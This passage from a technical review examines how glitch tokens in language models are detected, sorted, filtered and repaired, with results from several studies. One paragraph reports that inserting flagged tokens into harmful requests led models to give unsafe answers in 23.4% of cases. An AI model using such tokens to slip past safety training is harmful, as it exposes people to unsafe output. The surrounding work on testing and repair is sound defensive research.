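Mistral-7B looks more than twice as bad as Llama-2-7B in the first test but better in the other three. The results probably differ because Mistral-7B has more tokens with almost no training, while the chat version of Llama-2-7B has more trouble repeating strings in general. The search method is not the reason, since Llama-2-7B also did worse when Wu and colleagues tested the 2,000 tokens with the shortest embeddings in each model: 186 failed, compared with 130 in Mistral-7B.

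A count of glitch tokens is useful only if it comes with the exact model version, the types of token excluded, the number of tokens tested, the full prompts and the rule for deciding that a token failed. If the search stopped early, the count is a minimum. Comparing the counts for two models is informative only if the tester used the same procedure for both, and even then the difference may reflect how well each model follows the prompt.

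## What people decide when they review a flagged list

A flagged list contains tokens that failed a test for different reasons. Before using the list, a reviewer has to find out why each token failed and decide whether to delete it, block it, repair it or leave it alone. Programs can do much of this work, but only for some purposes.

### Sorting doubtful flags by cause

The lists by Li and colleagues contain many doubtful flags, and their paper prints examples of the wrong answers. The clearest case is the offensive word that GPT-4 declined to repeat. The study's own definition applies only if the model complies "without safety or privacy objections", so this reply should not have counted, but the automatic scoring did not check that condition. Such cases are rare. Refusals and other statements that the model could not do the task made up 1% of GPT-4's repetition failures and 2.7% of its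 spelling failures, and the other six models produced none.

Spelling failures, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo's misspelling of "hierarchy", are a larger group. Llama-2-13B-chat spelled "marzo", Italian for "March", as m-a-r-c-h-o. That answer contains the English word, so the model had evidently learned the token's meaning.

In other cases the model seems to have misunderstood the prompt. Between 16% and 28% of each model's repetition failures were replies that echoed the question or asked for clarification. These should not all be dismissed as prompt artefacts, because a model may echo the prompt when it cannot interpret the token inside it. When asked to repeat "BundleOrNil", GPT-3.5-Turbo copied only the opening words of the reply. Fell (2023), in *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens*, used a different prompt and also found that ChatGPT could not repeat this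 token.

Punctuation causes similar confusion, because a model may not be able to tell where the string begins and ends. Yedidia (2023), in *SmartyHeaderCode*, therefore searched 2,000 tokens of GPT-4's vocabulary but tested only those made of Roman letters and spaces. This rule would remove at least 84% of Li and colleagues' list for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which has the same vocabulary as GPT-4. Some of the removed tokens may be real glitches, and they matter to anyone who works with code. Even with the rule, Yedidia's program produced "a fair number of false positives".

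Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect the result. Fell asked ChatGPT to repeat 28,000 tokens in lists of 200, and noticed that some ordinary tokens began to behave like glitch tokens after repeated use in one conversation. Fell therefore retested every token missing from ChatGPT's replies in two new conversations, then asked for its spelling and meaning. The final lists contain 49 tokens that ChatGPT struggled to repeat. GPT-3.5-Turbo later repeated four of these correctly through OpenAI's developer interface, and Fell marked them as borderline.

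Reserved tokens are another source of doubtful flags. Developers often leave spare entries in a vocabulary to add functions later without changing the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo found 1,542 untrained special tokens in Jamba. These tokens are harmless as long as no user's text can produce them, but some tokenizers convert the written name of a special token into the token itself.

The hardest tokens to classify are fragments that never stand alone, the "headless" tokens of the 2023 search. For example, ChatGPT completed "oralType" to "TemporalType". Fell left most of these out because their behaviour was simple. That makes sense in a search for strange behaviour, but a programmer who needs an exact copy of such a string would still get the wrong one.

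### Why the purpose matters

Whether a flag is correct depends partly on what someone plans to do with the token:

| Purpose | What the reviewer needs to know | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a tokenizer | Whether text uses the token, and whether longer tokens are built from it | Removing a useful building block |
| Filtering input | Whether a user can produce the token, and what harm it does | Blocking ordinary text |
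| Repairing a model | Whether the model handles the same string better in other pieces | Making a working token worse |

A list with many common tokens is nearly useless for a filter. The tokens that Li and colleagues flagged made up 2.2% of the larger ShareGPT collection on average. If these tokens were spread evenly, a filter that rejected any message containing one would block 89% of 100-token messages.

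A token's frequency in ordinary text matters less if the filter is meant to stop attacks, since an attacker can choose the rarest token on the list. Tang and colleagues put flagged tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests. When GlitchPatch split the flagged tokens into other pieces, the rate fell to 6.1%. The text of the requests was the same, so the original tokens seem to account for roughly three quarters of the unsafe answers.

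People who clean a tokenizer may also want to remove tokens that the model handles well. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the vocabulary of GPT-4o, which has more than 1,600 tokens of three or more Chinese characters. Six experts with doctorates in fields including Chinese linguistics, sociology and computer science labelled these tokens by hand. They marked 773, or 46.6%, as polluted, meaning undesirable, uncommon or useless in normal Chinese. Of these, 459 referred to online gambling and 219 to adult content.

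GPT-4o repeated 54.2% of the polluted tokens correctly, compared with 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens, so pollution is a warning sign. Miyashita also found clusters of offensive vocabulary in Qwen2.5-1.5B whose weights suggest that the words appeared too often in training, not too rarely. A reviewer who treats offensive content as proof of a glitch would mislabel these words and the polluted tokens that GPT-4o repeated correctly.

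#### What happens when someone deletes the flagged tokens

The most obvious use of a flagged list is to stop the tokenizer from producing the tokens on it. Tang and colleagues tried this on two finished models by deleting the merge rule that creates each flagged token, so that the tokenizer would leave the string in smaller pieces. They then re-encoded the whole vocabulary and repeated the three probes.

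| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged tokens before deletion | 22,026 | 29,451 |
| Flagged tokens that became normal | 36.82% (about 8,110) | 40.73% (about 11,995) |
| Normal tokens that began to fail | 9.73% (about 10,336) | 6.48% (about 14,183) |
| Failing share of vocabulary, before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Failing share of vocabulary, after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

In both models, the deletions broke more tokens than they fixed. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, "rastructure" fails the probes, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure", which passes them. Without the merge rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model fails on it. Tang and colleagues also tried deleting the rules for the pieces of each flagged token, and then for the pieces of those pieces. The damage to normal tokens grew each time, while the share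 of repaired tokens went up and down.

The damage came from changing the merge rules for all text. When the group kept those rules and split only the flagged tokens into their two parts, the repair rates were about the same (38% and 42%), and no normal token changed.

A person who sees "rastructure" on a list would probably approve its removal, because it isn't a word. The reviewer also has to know which longer tokens are built from it, and a program can look that up in the merge rules. These percentages apply to models that have already learned "Infrastructure" as a single token. They don't predict the effect of removing the fragment before training, because the model could then learn the word in its new pieces.

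### Five tokens, five questions

Published tests let us compare five doubtful or typical cases. The first four failed a probe, and the last is on the list of polluted Chinese tokens.

| Token and model | Can text produce it? | Does it fail under other wordings? | Does it occur in real input? | What harm follows? | Where did it come from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " davidjl", GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | Rarely | The model gets a name wrong | Probably a Reddit username |
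| "hierarchy", GPT-3.5-Turbo | Yes | Only a spelling failure is known | Often | A wrong spelling | Ordinary English |
| "rastructure", Qwen3.8-27B | Yes, mainly through typing errors | Not reported | Rarely | Probably little | A step towards "Infrastructure" |
| Start-of-text marker, Jamba | Software normally adds it | Yes, under three prompts | Yes, at the start of a text | None known | Developers added it by hand |
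| "青青草" ("green grass"), GPT-4o | Yes | Not reported | Yes, in Chinese | The model may misread it | Pages about pornographic software |

Only " davidjl" is a clear glitch token. Besides the misreadings that Willison noted, Yedidia found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble repeating it under other prompts. Because it is rare, it is a low priority for repair but a good candidate for removal from the next tokenizer. A reviewer has to look it up in the right vocabulary. Willison gives its number as 23,282, which probably comes from GPT-2's older vocabulary, while Yedidia found it between 98,000 and 99,999 in GPT-4's vocabulary.

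A developer should not add "hierarchy" to any filter. Splitting the word into smaller pieces might help the model spell it, but spelling matters only in applications where users ask about letters. The experiment with merge rules suggests a repair for "rastructure" that affects only that fragment. Jamba's marker needs no action because the model has to read it but never needs to write it.

The right decision for "青青草" depends on what the review is for. Someone cleaning the training data would want to know that the token probably comes from pornographic pages, while someone building a filter would also see that the same characters can describe a lawn. The experts who worked with Zhang, Wang and colleagues needed a search engine to find the pornographic meaning, so the string alone would not have been enough even for a native speaker.

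### What the list leaves out

A reviewer who reads only flagged tokens can remove false positives but can't find the glitches that the detector missed.

#### Incomplete tokens

Partial UTF-8 tokens, which many detectors exclude, can still reach a model when two of them together form valid text. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025) suspected that these tokens depend heavily on their usual neighbours. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, they combined partial tokens into pairs that a model would hardly ever have seen, and the models often produced false or unrelated output. Splitting the same phrases into different tokens reduced the rate of these failures in Llama 3.1 by 90%. Because the combination causes the problem, testing every token individually could miss it.

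Sometimes the fault is a missing token, so the vocabulary has no entry to flag. Land and Bartolo found that StarCoder2's tokenizer has no token for one of the 256 possible byte values. If that byte occurs in the input, the tokenizer inserts the end-of-text marker instead. No currently assigned character uses the byte, but a user can still include it in the input. This fault is easier to find by checking the tokenizer than by prompting the model.

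#### Old lists

garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses, includes a glitch token probe with a fixed list of strings, drawn mainly from the 2023 search of GPT-2 and GPT-3. It puts them into six versions of the request to repeat a string, and a faster version of the probe uses only 100 of them. Neither version is active by default.

garak's documentation warns only that models "using the same tokenizer" are unlikely to be able to repeat these tokens. Most current models use a different one. GPT-4's tokenizer, for instance, splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp", all of which are common. A model that passes the garak probe has mostly shown that it can copy unusual strings made of ordinary tokens, which says little about the glitch tokens in its own vocabulary. There are exceptions such as " davidjl", which is a single token in both vocabularies.

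The list also still contains ".[", although Lao Mein found this punctuation token in almost every file of OpenWebText. Before reusing an old list, a tester should at least check which strings are single tokens in the new model. A short program can do this in seconds if the model's tokenizer is public.

#### Phrases reported as glitch tokens

Tang and colleagues list Claude Opus 5 among current models that still have glitch tokens. They cite a post by Hruss (2026), *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, about a prompt that consisted only of the words "see the below" followed by a dash on a separate line. The model responded with what looked like messages from other users. Hruss at first suspected a leak, then concluded that the model had treated the prompt as unfinished and continued it.

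The reports don't fit the explanation of a single faulty token. Variants such as "see the math proof below" also worked and produced proofs. One reader reproduced the behaviour in about 70% of attempts. Another failed more than 30 times in the Claude app but succeeded through Anthropic's developer interface.

The blog post *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* measured a related failure with 1,369 calls to Opus 5. The model often replied with an invented story or report when the message was just three dashes, which mark a horizontal line in Markdown, a simple formatting language. Two hash signs, which mark a Markdown heading, had the same effect, but the HTML code for a horizontal line did not.

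When the blogger sent three dashes through Anthropic's API without a system prompt, the model responded with a document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. With a one-line system prompt saying that the model was chatting with a user, it did so in none of 24 attempts. The added line doesn't change the embedding of the dashes, so a badly trained embedding is an unlikely cause. The model probably treated the message as the start of a document.

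A phrase can fail in ways that resemble a glitch token. Yedidia built a string from tokens to which GPT-2 assigned very low probability, leaving out the known glitch tokens. GPT-2 could not repeat the string, although it could copy a string of random letters about as long. A reviewer can tell whether a single token or the whole phrase causes the failure by testing each token on its own and then testing the same text with different token boundaries.

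### How far automatic checks can replace reviewers

The simplest substitute for a reviewer is a stricter test, such as Wu and colleagues' rule that a token must fail under three templates to be flagged. But GPT-4 might refuse to repeat an offensive word under all three, and the program would flag the token with more confidence.

Tests in more realistic tasks come closer to measuring harm. Tang and colleagues found that 70.7% of flagged tokens caused at least one failure in such tests, but the figure is hard to interpret because they had no control group of normal tokens. Adding one would improve the test more than adding a reviewer would.

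#### Model judges

Some answers have no single correct wording, so a program can't score them by comparing strings. Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Terra to score these answers. It agreed with people on 94% of answers to questions about named things, but the sample was only 50 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. In the safety test, it agreed with people on 93% of 100 answers. It judged only the replies, and nobody tested whether it could tell a glitch token from a badly worded prompt.

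A model used to review flagged tokens may have glitch tokens of its own. Zhang, Wang and colleagues could not use GPT models to search other vocabularies for polluted tokens, because the models couldn't interpret many of those tokens correctly. They chose DeepSeek-V3, whose vocabulary doesn't contain GPT's polluted tokens, to grade GPT's explanations. For the search, they trained a Chinese model, GLM-4-32B, on labels from human experts and gave it the top ten Google results for each token. This replaced most of the manual work, but six experts first had to define the categories and label the examples.

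Models can also be used to critique a study's conclusions. In the Opus 5 experiments, GPT-5.6-sol reviewed the analysis and recalculated the statistics, and the blogger withdrew two findings as a result.

#### Keeping a repair only if it helps

For repairs, it may not be necessary to decide whether a token is a true glitch token. Tang and colleagues test each possible replacement and keep it only if the model does better. GlitchPatch calculates the benefit from twelve prompts:

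U = F/12 − 2B/P − 0.02 × A/8.

F is the number of failed prompts that the replacement fixes, and B is the number of passed prompts that it breaks. P is the number of prompts the model originally passed, and A is the number of tokens the replacement adds. The program requires U to be above 0.05.

Suppose a model passes nine of the twelve prompts with the original token. A replacement that fixes two of the three failures, breaks nothing and adds two tokens has a benefit of 2/12 − 0.005, or 0.16, so it qualifies. If it also breaks one of the nine, the benefit falls by 2/9 to −0.06, and the program rejects it. A replacement must also pass three separate check prompts, and the best candidate must then pass four more. If it fails any of those, the program keeps the original token.

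For Qwen3.8-27B, the repair process produced replacements for 89.2% of the flagged tokens, and 87.5% of all flagged tokens passed the original three probes afterward. A wrong flag does little damage because the token either stays as it was or gets a replacement that works better in the tests. This is the best argument against manual review, at least for repairs. The argument is weaker for filters, where a wrong flag blocks a user's text. It is also limited because the test prompts cover only repetition, spelling and length.

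Automatic testing also showed the damage from deleting merge rules. People had to decide that normal tokens were worth testing, but the program retested them and found that "Infrastructure" was broken without a reviewer having to notice.

### What human reviewers add, and where they fail

People are most useful for tracing a group of bad tokens to its cause. Land and Bartolo found odd tokens in Cohere's Command R models that combine the English flag with invisible characters. They traced these to a program for processing Wikipedia pages that converted pictures of flags into emojis. They submitted a correction, which the program's maintainers released. The fault could have affected other models trained on the same pages. A list of failed probes would have identified the bad tokens but not the one line of processing that produced them.

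Reviewers have trouble judging tokens from languages they don't know. The suspicious token " febbra" in Mistral's models might look like a random string to someone who doesn't know that it is part of the Italian word "febbraio" (February). Qwen's vocabulary includes correctly formed Korean characters that never occur in normal text, which only a Korean speaker would notice. A small team can't judge every entry by sight when a vocabulary covers dozens of languages.

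Time limits reviewers even more. Llama-3.1-8B has 22,026 flagged tokens, so at ten seconds each, one person would need 61 hours to read the list. Leaving out tokens that failed only the length probe would reduce this to 46 hours. Ten seconds is enough to compare a token with a reply, but not to search the web for its origin or try other prompts. A reviewed list would also need new tests whenever the model's weights change, just as Tang and colleagues rebuild their table of repairs after each change.

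Reviewing a random sample is more practical than reviewing the whole list. A sample of 400 tokens is enough to estimate the share of false positives to within about five percentage points. Reviewing it takes 67 minutes at ten seconds per token, or less than seven hours at a minute per token. The sample can also show which causes of false positives are common enough to justify a new automatic rule, such as one that detects refusals.

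No published study appears to measure whether human review makes a list of glitch tokens more accurate. The three people who sorted Li and colleagues' tokens into types didn't change which tokens were on the list. Fell and Yedidia filtered their results by hand but didn't compare the unfiltered and filtered lists against an independent test. To measure the effect of review, researchers would need to give reviewers a mix of flagged and unflagged tokens without telling them which were which, then compare their decisions with how the model handles the same tokens in new tasks.
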